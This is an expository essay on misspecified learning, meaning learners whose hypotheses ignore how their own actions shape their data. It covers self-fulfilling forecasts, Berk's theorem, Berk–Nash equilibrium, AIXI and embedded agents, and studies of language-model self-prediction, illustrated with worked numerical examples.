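# Misspecified self-models: the stable beliefs of learners that influence their own data

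## Learners that change the data they learn from

A learner has a misspecified self-model when every description of the world it can consider is wrong about how it affects what it observes. The learner may be a person, a firm, a statistical model that its owners retrain every month, or an AI system that answers questions about the future. In each case, the learner forms beliefs from data, acts or speaks on those beliefs, and so changes the data it receives next. Economists have developed much of the theory under the name misspecified learning. Computer scientists study a related problem, performative prediction, in which a published prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

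Suppose a food agency announces in spring that cooking oil will probably run short by autumn. Households respond by buying several months' supply, and by August the shelves are empty. The agency's models have terms for rainfall, crop yields and shipping, but none for its own announcements, so it concludes that the harvest was worse than early reports suggested. The next year it expects worse harvests and announces a higher risk, and households hoard a little more. The agency updated correctly on a real shortage, but none of its hypotheses allowed for the announcement being the cause. Do such a learner's beliefs eventually settle, and if so, where?

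Episodes roughly like this have happened. In December 1973 Harold Froehlich, a congressman from Wisconsin, warned of a potential shortage of toilet paper. Johnny Carson's television writers repeated the warning without the word "potential", and Carson's joke triggered panic buying across the United States, according to CBS News' *Remembering the great toilet paper shortage of 1973*. The rice crisis of 2007–08 is only a partial parallel, since no forecast started it. Childs and Kiawu (2009), in *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008*, found that trading prices tripled between November 2007 and late April 2008, although world production that season was the highest on record and stocks were growing. Vietnam, India and other exporters had restricted sales, several large importers bought in panic because they feared still higher prices, and a weak dollar and record oil prices added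 to the rise. An analyst with a price series and a model of harvests might well have inferred a crop failure that never happened. Shoppers also do not react to every warning. Dolan (2026), in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online*, describes five years of supermarket checkout data in which news coverage led to stockpiling only when online searches also rose.

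The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Merton remarked that whoever made such a prediction will afterwards point to what happened as evidence of having been right all along. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) makes this mistake about causes part of the definition. A belief leads to behaviour that makes the belief true, and at least some of the people involved think the belief merely reflected what was already the case. Biggs does not count the British convention of driving on the left, because drivers know they keep left because they expect others to. Biggs also considers the mistake reasonable, because plenty of banks do fail from insolvency and the two kinds of failure look alike to the people involved.

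### Hypotheses, beliefs and fit

A learner starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world it can choose from. In the simplest cases, each hypothesis is a probability distribution over observations. For a coin, the hypothesis 0.6 is the claim that heads has probability 0.6 on every toss. A prior gives each hypothesis a weight before any data arrive. Bayesian updating then multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observed data, and rescales the weights to sum to one. "Belief" here means only this distribution of weights, so a computer program can have beliefs in the same sense as a person.

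Updating shifts weight among the hypotheses in the class but cannot add new ones. A learner is misspecified when its class does not contain the process that generates its data, and then no amount of data will lead it to the truth. The food agency may have thousands of hypotheses about harvests, but it is misspecified because none of them includes an effect of its announcements on shortages.

What a misspecified learner can still do is find the least bad hypothesis, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence for short) measures how bad each one is. If outcomes y really occur with probabilities q(y), and hypothesis θ gives them probabilities qθ(y), then

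KL(q ‖ qθ) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / qθ(y) )

where the sum runs over all outcomes and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the everyday sense. Take a coin that lands heads one time in ten. On the number line the hypothesis 0.01 lies slightly closer to 0.1 than the hypothesis 0.2 does, yet its divergence is about 0.144 against 0.037, because heads keep turning up that ought, on the hypothesis 0.01, to be very rare.

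### Berk's theorem

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) covers the case of a misspecified Bayesian learner, one whose hypotheses are all false, that has no influence on its data. It shows that, under certain conditions, the learner's posterior probability concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses called the "asymptotic carrier", which may have more than one member. When the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, this set consists of the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

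Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a modern version with a short proof. After t observations, the weight on hypothesis θ is proportional to its prior weight times exp(−S), where S is the sum of log( q(y) / qθ(y) ) over those observations. By the law of large numbers, S divided by t approaches the KL divergence of θ, so exp(−S) shrinks roughly like exp(−t · KL). If two hypotheses differ in divergence by ρ, the ratio of the worse one's weight to the better one's shrinks roughly like exp(−tρ), which approaches zero as data accumulate, however small ρ is.

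The proof requires a prior that gives some weight to hypotheses near the best fit, a hypothesis class that is closed and bounded, and limits on how far the hypotheses can disagree with the truth about any one outcome. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe. A similar result holds outside Bayesian statistics. Esponda and Pouzo cite a 1982 result by the econometrician Halbert White that maximum likelihood, which chooses the hypothesis that makes the data most probable, converges to the same best fit.

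Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the theorem with a fair coin. Suppose the learner's class contains only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as probabilities of heads, so that the true value, 0.5, is missing. Their divergences are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, and belief settles on 0.6 because it has the smallest. If 100 tosses produce exactly 50 heads, a learner that began with equal weights holds 0.6 to be almost 800 times as probable as 0.3, the next best value. With more tosses, it becomes practically certain that the probability of heads is 0.6, even though the coin is fair.

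Now let the class be {0.25, 0.75}. The two hypotheses fit a fair coin equally badly, and the learner's belief never settles. Each head triples the odds on 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so from an even start, five more heads than tails make the odds 243 to 1 in favour of 0.75. For a fair coin, the excess of heads over tails is a random walk without drift, which returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every bound in both directions. The learner therefore keeps switching between near certainty in one hypothesis and near certainty in the other, whatever the prior weights, provided that neither is zero. After 10,000 tosses, the excess of heads or tails is typically several dozen, so the learner is almost certain of a hypothesis that it will later reject. Berk's paper already contained an example of this failure to converge.

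### When the best fit depends on behaviour

The learner's actions don't affect the coin, so each hypothesis has a single divergence from the true distribution, and anyone who knew that distribution could compute the best fit in advance. The food agency's announcements, however, affect how often shortages occur. Esponda and Pouzo therefore write the divergence as K(θ, a), a function of both the hypothesis θ and the action a, and average it over the actions the learner takes in the long run. The best-fitting hypothesis can thus depend on how the learner behaves.

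Belief in turn guides behaviour, and that behaviour produces new data. A belief can last only if it is still the hypothesis that best fits those data. Mathematically, such a belief is a fixed point, a value that a process maps back to itself. Economists call behaviour that is optimal given such a belief a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

In a hypothetical example, the agency announces a shortage probability x each year, and a shortage then occurs with probability f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8x. The reaction function f gives the expected outcome once the forecast x is public. If the agency announced no risk, bad harvests alone would cause a shortage one year in ten. The agency's hypothesis class contains every constant shortage rate from 0 to 1, and the agency always announces its current best estimate. If it starts by announcing 0.1, shortages occur in 18 per cent of years, so the best-fitting rate is 0.18. But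 if it then announces 0.18, shortages occur in 24.4 per cent of years. The announced rate equals the resulting shortage rate only at x = 0.5, the solution of 0.1 + 0.8x = x.

When the agency announces a 0.5 chance of shortage, shortages occur in half of all years, so its hypothesis has zero divergence on the data that its own announcements produce. By contrast, the learner who settled on 0.6 for a fair coin favoured a hypothesis whose divergence stayed positive, which a long enough count of heads would have revealed. The agency's error is about harvests, which it believes fail one year in two when they fail one year in ten.

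### The early debate on public predictions

The concern that forecasts can change what they predict is older than the mathematics of misspecified learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, he reasoned that any forecast published with authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Twenty years later, Merton contrasted this with natural science, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also mentioned the opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents what it foretells. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. The formal reply to Morgenstern came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social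 Events*, and Herbert Simon proved that a public prediction can change the course of events and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Simon studied the effect of election forecasts on voters.

For a single quantity, the proof is short. Let both the forecast x and the outcome f(x) lie between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the outcome cannot be below the forecast, and at x = 1 it cannot be above it. If f is continuous (has no jumps), the difference f(x) − x must equal zero for some x in that range, and that forecast equals the outcome it causes. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to many quantities. The argument also works for self-defeating forecasts. With the reaction function f(x) = 0.9 − 0.8x, where a higher forecast of a shortage makes the shortage less likely, a forecast of 0.5 again comes true.

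The theorem establishes that a correct forecast exists, but a forecaster may still be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, and might never learn it. There may also be several correct forecasts, which Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, treats as the usual case. In richer models, there may be none. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

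An accurate forecast may also fail to exist when outcomes respond discontinuously to forecasts. Suppose that a shortage is certain after any forecast probability below 0.5 and impossible after any other. No single forecast then matches the resulting probability of a shortage. A forecaster who chooses between 0.49 and 0.50 with equal probability comes close on average, because the mean forecast is 0.495 and shortages occur half the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved much more generally that forecasters who may randomise can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average and pass a chosen list of further tests, even when outcomes respond discontinuously. It also showed that predictions can pass such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, so accuracy in this sense is only a weak reason to favour a prediction.

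Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon imagined a forecaster who understands the public's reaction and deliberately solves f(x) = x. The food agency reaches the same solution by announcing the frequencies it observes, without suspecting that the public reacts. In this example, then, an accurate forecast doesn't require the knowledge of the reaction that Palacio-Vera considers so hard to obtain. The agency would still need that knowledge to decide what to announce, because a forecaster who knew f would see that announcing zero, though slightly wrong, would cut shortages from one year in two to one in ten.

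## Identifying what the learner's model leaves out about itself

To identify what a learner's model leaves out, an analyst has to write down what actually happens, what the learner is able to suppose, and where the two differ. Let a be the learner's action, which may be a price, a dose or a published forecast, and let y be the outcome it then observes. The true process is Q(y|a), the probability of outcome y when the learner does a. Each hypothesis θ assigns its own probability, Qθ(y|a), for every action open to the learner, including actions it never takes. A learner is misspecified if no θ makes Qθ match Q for every action and outcome. For the food agency, a is the announced probability x. The true probability of a shortage is 0.1 + 0.8x, but every hypothesis treats it as a constant θ, so the agency's model leaves out the term 0.8x.

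Some gaps in a learner's model have nothing to do with the learner. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) describes a central bank that knows pegging its currency to the dollar raises the probability of a boom by a third. The bank thinks the probability without a peg is either one third or two thirds, but it is one half. The bank's model is misspecified, but its self-model is correct, because every hypothesis it considers includes the true effect of its own policy.

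### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The food agency's self-model entirely leaves out the agency's effect on outcomes. Fudenberg and colleagues call outcomes "subjectively exogenous" when every hypothesis gives the same outcome distribution for every action, so that Qθ(y|a) = Qθ(y|a′) for all θ, a and a′. Causation neglect occurs when a learner has such a hypothesis class but its actions do affect outcomes. A weather forecaster's class may also leave out any effect of forecasts, but this is not a mistake because forecasts do not affect the weather. Fudenberg and colleagues consider total neglect a fairly stark assumption, and write that a learner would more typically recognise its effect on some aspects of the outcome and miss others. The food agency, for example, might know that its announcements bring in telephone calls.

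In their example, a seller chooses between low output (1 unit) and high output (2 units). A rival sees the choice and then produces 1 or 2 units, choosing 2 with probability 2/3 after low output but only 1/3 after high output. The seller earns a(4.5 − a − y), where a is its own output and y is the rival's, so high output earns more on average (2.33 against 1.83). The seller, however, believes that the rival chooses without looking at the seller's output, and each of its hypotheses is a single probability that the rival produces 2 units. A seller that keeps output low will learn that this probability is about 2/3. It then calculates that high output would earn only 1.67, so it keeps output low and never finds out that high output would make the rival less likely to produce 2 units.

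A learner may also know that its actions matter but hold a fixed, false belief about one of its own traits. In the notation, Qθ(y|a) varies with a, but θ covers only features of the outside world, and the parameter for the learner's own trait is fixed at a wrong value. Economists have studied this mostly for ability. A manager who is wrongly certain of being excellent at the job will find sales disappointing and can only blame the staff or the market, because none of the manager's hypotheses includes a less able manager. If the manager then supervises the staff more closely, the results change again, and so does the inference. There is some evidence that people learn this way. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) cites an experiment by Goette and Kozakiewicz whose subjects updated according to a misspecified model when their own ability was involved.

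A learner can also be wrong about how long its actions take to have an effect. Football fans, for example, credit or blame the current manager for results that partly reflect a predecessor's decisions. In *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, Li and Pei (2020) study a learner whose model class includes the true relation between actions and outcomes, but who attributes each outcome to the action from the wrong period. This error does no lasting harm if the learner settles on one action, because this period's action is then the same as last period's, but it can do severe harm if the learner keeps switching actions.

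In one of Li and Pei's examples, a learner chooses between two actions that affect the outcome one period later, but it believes the effect is immediate. Action 0 nearly always produces outcome y1, and action 1 nearly always produces y0. A rare outcome, y2, is the only one with a reward, and it is twice as likely after action 0, so action 0 is better. Besides the truth, the learner considers two false hypotheses. Under F0, y0 is about twice as common as y1 whatever the learner does, and action 0 is better. Under F1, y1 is about twice as common as y0, and action 1 is better. While the learner takes action 0, it sees mostly y1, which favours F1, so it switches to action 1. The next outcome still comes from action 0 and is almost certainly y1, but the learner attributes it to action 1. That combination is very unlikely under the true hypothesis. Soon action 1 produces a run of y0, which favours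 F0, and the learner switches back. The true hypothesis loses more weight at each switch than it regains in between. With a suitable prior, the learner takes the better action at most slightly more than half the time. Li and Pei prove that in other cases it almost never does.

### Wrong readings of one's own actions

The seller, the manager and the fans are wrong about the effects of an action. A learner can also be wrong about what caused its actions, and this matters whenever it uses its own past behaviour as data.

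In the model of Heidhues and colleagues, a person sees a private signal s, acts on it, and later remembers the action but not the signal. The person maximises an objective v but later assumes that they were maximising a more flattering objective ṽ, and never revises that assumption. As an invented example, suppose that a student's nights out each month equal s − βh, where s is how enjoyable the parties are, h = 8 is the harm to later grades, and β is the weight the student gives to the future. The true β is 0.5, but the student believes it is 0.75. If s is 12, the student goes out eight times. The student later remembers the eight nights and concludes that s must have been 14, because that is the value at which someone with β = 0.75 would go out eight times. The student now overestimates how enjoyable the parties were, which is a reason to go to more of them.

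For a broad group of such problems, Heidhues and colleagues show that the misreading moves people's behaviour further from how they wish to behave. The misreading can also be hard to detect, because people in a stable situation may learn to predict their own behaviour perfectly. The error appears when circumstances change. A smoker may correctly expect to keep smoking through a stressful period at work but wrongly expect to stop when it ends. Heidhues and colleagues argue that this pattern fits data on experienced payday-loan borrowers, who mispredicted how they would respond to new incentives. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has explicitly tested for this "apparent sophistication".

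The student's nights out did carry information about the parties, because the student knew s when choosing. Sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series, can draw inferences from choices that carry no information. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. When the model itself chooses, with no information about where the prize is, it picks each box with probability 1/2. If it then updates on its own choice as it did on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, although the correct probability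 is still 1/2. If the expert had made a mistake one time in ten, the model would assign a probability of 0.9, which would also be unjustified.

Let θ be the location of the prize and o what the model finds in the box. A model that treats its choice a as evidence calculates

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle factor is how likely the expert was to open box a with the prize at θ. When the model makes the choice itself, that factor should go:

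P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action the learner set itself rather than observed. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a learner cannot learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects". They imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and then treats its own sentence as evidence about the menu.

In the expert's records, a box that an expert opened always contains a prize. For a box that the model opens, Q(prize | a) is one half. Probabilities alone cannot determine which of the two applies to a problem. If opening a box caused the prize to be there, the model's certainty would be justified. The delusion also disappears if the model can see θ, or if its observations are rich enough to reveal it. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, avoids the problem by treating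 actions as settings chosen from outside the model, without explaining them. Ortega and colleagues also showed that a suitable error signal in supervised training can teach a network to treat data as either evidence or interventions.

### Why an ideal learner may be unable to include itself

An outsider could repair most of these hypothesis classes by adding what they lack. The food agency needs only one more parameter, for the slope of the public's reaction. AIXI, the most capable learner in theory, is harder to repair. Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn about almost any environment and plan optimally within it. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can generate (strictly, those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), with more weight on simpler ones. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices,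 so a world with an AIXI agent in it lies outside the class. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), an extension of the theory addressed this shortcoming in 2025.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses specifies how observations depend on its actions, so this is not causation neglect. But AIXI has no hypothesis about where those actions come from. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is running the player. The omission matters when something in the world could alter the agent's workings, or when other agents are trying to predict it.

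Game theorists had met the second difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy with a large hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding a missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the set that player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, and with them player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's set. Adding that one changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. The solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best strategies of learners who use that same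 class.

Small classes of this kind exist. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) recount Kalai and Lehrer's example in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some round t, or until another player defects, and defects from then on. Whatever weights a player gives to the possible values of t, the best reply is also in the class. For richer classes, the literature after 1993 consisted largely of impossibility results.

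*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) offered a way out. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, and is unrelated to question-answering AI systems. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a machine is to produce a given output, even when that machine can consult the same oracle. Suppose a machine asks whether it is more likely to output A than B, and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. An oracle that always answered yes would be wrong because the machine would always output B, and one that always answered no would be wrong because the machine would always output A. A reflective oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The machine then outputs A exactly half the time, and the rules allow a random answer when the probability is exactly one half. The forecaster who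 alternated at random between announcing 0.49 and 0.50 used much the same method.

Wyeth and colleagues used this tool to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and, for every reasonable prior over the class, the optimal strategies of Bayesian players with that prior. This completed work that two of them had published with Fallenstein in 2016. They also showed that a program can approximate these strategies ever more closely, although it can never compute how close its approximation is.

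Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct way to make an agent predict itself, which they call joint AIXI. It uses one universal distribution to predict the whole history, including its own actions. They tested it on perhaps the simplest environment, where each observation copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to certainty, while ordinary AIXI learns the rule. The proof allows an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. A standard rescaling of its probabilities also lets it learn any deterministic environment of this type. The result therefore shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee of convergence, but does not show that it would fail in use.

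Meulemans and colleagues combined joint prediction with a grain of truth. Each hypothesis of their "embedded" agent is a complete universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. They proved the existence of a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor whose hypotheses include machines that can query the predictor. The hypothesis class of an agent that uses it contains the universe the agent inhabits, and the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history it actually produces. However, all such agents must share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. An older construction with reflective oracles avoids both restrictions, but its treatment of machines that never halt is more arbitrary. Both constructions assume unlimited computation, so neither is a design for a real system.

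These embedded agents deliberately treat their own actions as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues warn against. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it takes its own choice to cooperate as a sign that the copy will cooperate too. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the danger lies in having a false account of where one's actions come from. In the case of the boxes, the factor P(a|θ) misleads the model because it describes an expert who knew where the prize was. A model with a correct hypothesis about itself would set P(a|θ) to one half for either location, so the factor would cancel and treating the choice as evidence would do no harm. Two copies of one program do have a common cause, so a correct hypothesis makes one copy's choice informative about the other's. Philosophers still dispute whether an agent should cooperate because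 of such evidence, given that its choice has no causal effect on the copy.

### What a neural network represents about itself

Nobody has written down a neural network's hypothesis class, so an analyst can start with the inputs. If a network forecasts shortages from rainfall and crop yields, and never receives its own past forecasts or anything that reveals them, it cannot relate shortages to those forecasts. A language model is trained on such a wide range of text that its inputs rule out very little, so the analyst has to test the model.

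In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models know things about their own behaviour that an outside observer could not learn from examples. They gave a model a prompt, such as a choice about whether to charge customers for software updates. Separately, they asked what it would do given that prompt, for instance whether it would pick the option that brings in more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Before further training, they predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of task that this training had not included. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

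That improvement might have come from the examples alone, so the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. If the examples were all that mattered, the second model should have done equally well, but in every pairing the model predicting itself did better. Llama 70B, for example, predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though they had given it no new facts about itself. The advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models, from 2023 and 2024, struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

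This is evidence of only part of a self-model. Meulemans and colleagues divide an embedded agent's predictions into the probability of its next action given the history, and the probability of the next observation given the history and that action. Binder and colleagues measured something like the first, but causation neglect is a defect in the second. A language model could predict perfectly that it would call a shortage likely, and still represent shortages as independent of what it says.

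*From Prediction to Self* (2026), a study of very small neural systems, measures more directly whether a system's actions enter its predictions. Its "agency gain" is how much a model's prediction error falls when the model receives the system's action as an extra input. The study also found an "encoding gap": a system may use its own action to predict what happens next even though a linear readout cannot recover that action from its internal state. Failing to find a network's actions represented in its internal state therefore does not show that its predictions ignore them.

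The measure misses the influence of a learner like the food agency when its announcements do not vary. Suppose the agency announced 0.1 in half of all years and 0.9 in the other half. Shortages would then occur at rates of 0.18 and 0.82. A model that knew the announcement would have an average squared error of about 0.15, against 0.25 for one that always predicted 0.5, so the gain would be about 0.10. But if the agency announces 0.5 every year, both models predict 0.5 and have an error of 0.25. The gain is then zero, even though the announcements have raised the shortage rate from one year in ten to one in two.

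## Finding the beliefs at which learning can stop

After writing down the true process and the learner's hypotheses, an analyst can look for beliefs that the learner would keep after seeing the data those beliefs lead it to produce. In 1973 the economist Frank Hahn described equilibrium as a state in which new data no longer lead people to revise their theories. Economists soon applied similar ideas to firms with wrong theories of their markets but, according to Esponda and Pouzo, did not connect them systematically to Berk's theorem. Esponda and Pouzo made that connection in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) and named the resulting equilibrium.

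Suppose the learner has settled into a pattern of behaviour σ, in which it takes action a for a share σ(a) of the time. For each action, K(θ, a) is the KL divergence of hypothesis θ from the true outcome probabilities. The overall misfit of θ is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the learner takes each action:

K(θ, σ) = Σ σ(a) · K(θ, a)

The best-fit set Θ(σ) contains the hypotheses that minimize this average. An action the learner never takes has weight zero, so a hypothesis can be badly wrong about that action and still fit perfectly.

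Behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that gives weight only to hypotheses in Θ(σ) and under which every action the learner takes under σ has the highest expected payoff. When several learners interact, each must have such a belief. Esponda and Pouzo point out that much of the theory also works for learners that follow a rule other than maximising a payoff, as long as the rule responds to beliefs in a sufficiently regular way. The food agency, which simply announces its best estimate, is such a learner.

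### An overconfident worker

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the definition with a worker who chooses an effort a. The worker's output is (α + a)θ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1, where α is the worker's ability and θ is the return on ability and effort. Let effort cost a²/2, and let the true values of α and θ both be 1. The worker is certain that α = 2 and learns only about θ.

To find the best fit, take any effort a. Average output is really 1 + a, while hypothesis θ implies (2 + a)θ. For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared difference between their means, so

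K(θ, a) = ½ · ( (2 + a)θ − (1 + a) )²

This is zero at θ = (1 + a)/(2 + a), which is below the true value of 1 at every level of effort. The worker expects too much output and can explain the shortfall only by concluding that the return is low.

For any θ, the worker expects to earn (2 + a)θ − a²/2 from effort a. An extra unit of effort adds θ to output and a to cost, so the optimal effort is a = θ.

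In equilibrium both equations hold, so a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0. The positive solution is a = θ = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. A worker who knew the truth would maximise (1 + a) − a²/2 by choosing a = 1. The worker earns about 1.43 on average in equilibrium, compared with 1.50 at the optimum.

Overconfidence does harm here only because it distorts what the worker learns about θ. Ability does not change what an extra unit of effort adds, so a worker who overestimated it but knew that θ = 1 would still choose the right effort. Suppose the worker starts out believing the truth about θ and chooses an effort of 1. The worker expects an output of 3, gets 2 on average, and lowers the estimate of θ to 2/3. Effort then falls to 2/3, average output is again lower than expected (1.67 against 1.78), and the estimate falls to 0.625. Effort and the estimate eventually settle at 0.618, where expected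 and actual output are both 1.618. Esponda and Pouzo trace this result to a 2018 model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, in which learning takes an overconfident person further from the optimum. They also describe a model by Ba and Gindin in which two people's efforts benefit each other, and a little overconfidence can leave both better off by raising their efforts.

### A seller with two stable outputs

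The seller that neglects causation produces 1 or 2 units and believes that its rival chooses without seeing its output. Let p be the probability the seller assigns to the rival producing 2 units, so that the rival's expected output is 1 + p. The seller's payoff is a(4.5 − a − y), where a is its own output and y is the rival's. It therefore expects 2.5 − p from low output and 3 − 2p from high output, and high output looks better whenever p is below 1/2.

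If the seller keeps output low, it estimates p = 2/3, which fits its data perfectly and leads it to keep output low. If it keeps output high, the rival produces 2 units only one third of the time, so the best fit is p = 1/3, and the seller keeps output high. Both outputs are therefore Berk–Nash equilibria.

| Output the seller keeps to | Best-fit p | Low output: believed payoff | Low output: true payoff | High output: believed payoff | High output: true payoff |
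|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1 unit) | 2/3 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| High (2 units) | 1/3 | 2.17 | 1.83 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

In both rows, the seller is right about the output it produces and wrong about the other one. At low output, this mistake costs it 0.5 per round. At high output, it costs nothing, because the seller is already choosing the right action. The seller's hypothesis class is the same in both cases, so the class alone does not determine how much harm causation neglect does. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the seller can end up at either output, whatever weights it initially gives to the possible values of p, as long as it rules none of them out.

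### Existence and convergence

Esponda and Pouzo proved in 2016 that every game with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, under mild conditions on the hypothesis class. The equilibrium may require the learner to vary its action, even when it faces no opponent. Their example, which goes back to a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, is a monopolist that can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. The monopolist believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, so every hypothesis understates how strongly the price affects sales.

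While the monopolist charges 2, its best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. This hypothesis predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, which would raise revenue from 68 to 100, so the monopolist raises its price. While it charges 10, its revenue is only 20, and every best-fit hypothesis predicts revenue between 53 and 60 at a price of 2, so it cuts its price again. Neither price is stable, and in the only equilibrium the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best fit is then α = 40 and β = 10/3, which predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. The monopolist need not choose at random, because its price can switch as its belief moves back and forth. If the share of time it spends at each price converges, the equilibrium gives those shares.

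The usual proof that a Nash equilibrium exists does not work here, because the set of best replies can have gaps when beliefs depend on behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo therefore add small random shocks to the payoffs, which make behaviour change smoothly with belief. They find a fixed point among the beliefs and then let the shocks shrink to zero.

The theorem can fail if a hypothesis rules out something that happens. Suppose that action A succeeds a quarter of the time and action B three quarters of the time. The learner considers two hypotheses. The first is right about B but implies that A never succeeds, and the second implies that both succeed a quarter of the time. Suppose also that the learner prefers A under the first hypothesis and B under the second, given the payoffs. If it ever takes A and succeeds, it permanently rejects the first hypothesis and then prefers B. But if it always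 takes B, the first hypothesis fits perfectly, so the learner prefers A. So no behaviour is an equilibrium. Adding hypotheses in which A succeeds very rarely would satisfy the theorem's conditions and restore an equilibrium.

These equilibria matter mainly because a learner's behaviour can converge only to them. Suppose the learner settles on an action a*. From then on, its outcomes are independent draws from Q(y|a*), so by the reasoning behind Berk's theorem its belief concentrates on the best-fit set for a*. If a* is not an equilibrium, then for every belief confined to that set, some other action has a strictly higher expected payoff. Expected payoffs change continuously with belief, so another action must also have a higher expected payoff once the learner's belief is close enough to the set. The learner would then switch, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled.

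The argument also applies to patient learners, which may give up some payoff now in order to learn, provided that all the best-fit hypotheses make the same predictions about the results of the actions the learner takes. The learner then gains no new information by repeating those actions. If it still prefers them to alternatives that might be informative, it would also prefer them on payoff alone.

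Learning does not always converge. The monopolist's price never settles, and a learner may be unable to settle on some equilibria. Esponda and Pouzo proved only a partial converse. If payoffs are subject to random shocks and the best-fit hypotheses agree about the actions taken, then for any given equilibrium, some prior will lead the learner to it. The learner must also be allowed to make small optimisation mistakes that vanish over time.

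### Errors about untried actions and errors in the data

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's behaviour is optimal given correct beliefs about the consequences of every action. Self-confirming equilibrium requires these beliefs to be correct only for the actions players take. A diner who orders the same dish every week may know exactly how good it is but be wrong about the rest of the menu. The diner's hypotheses may well include the truth about every dish, in which case the error comes from a lack of data.

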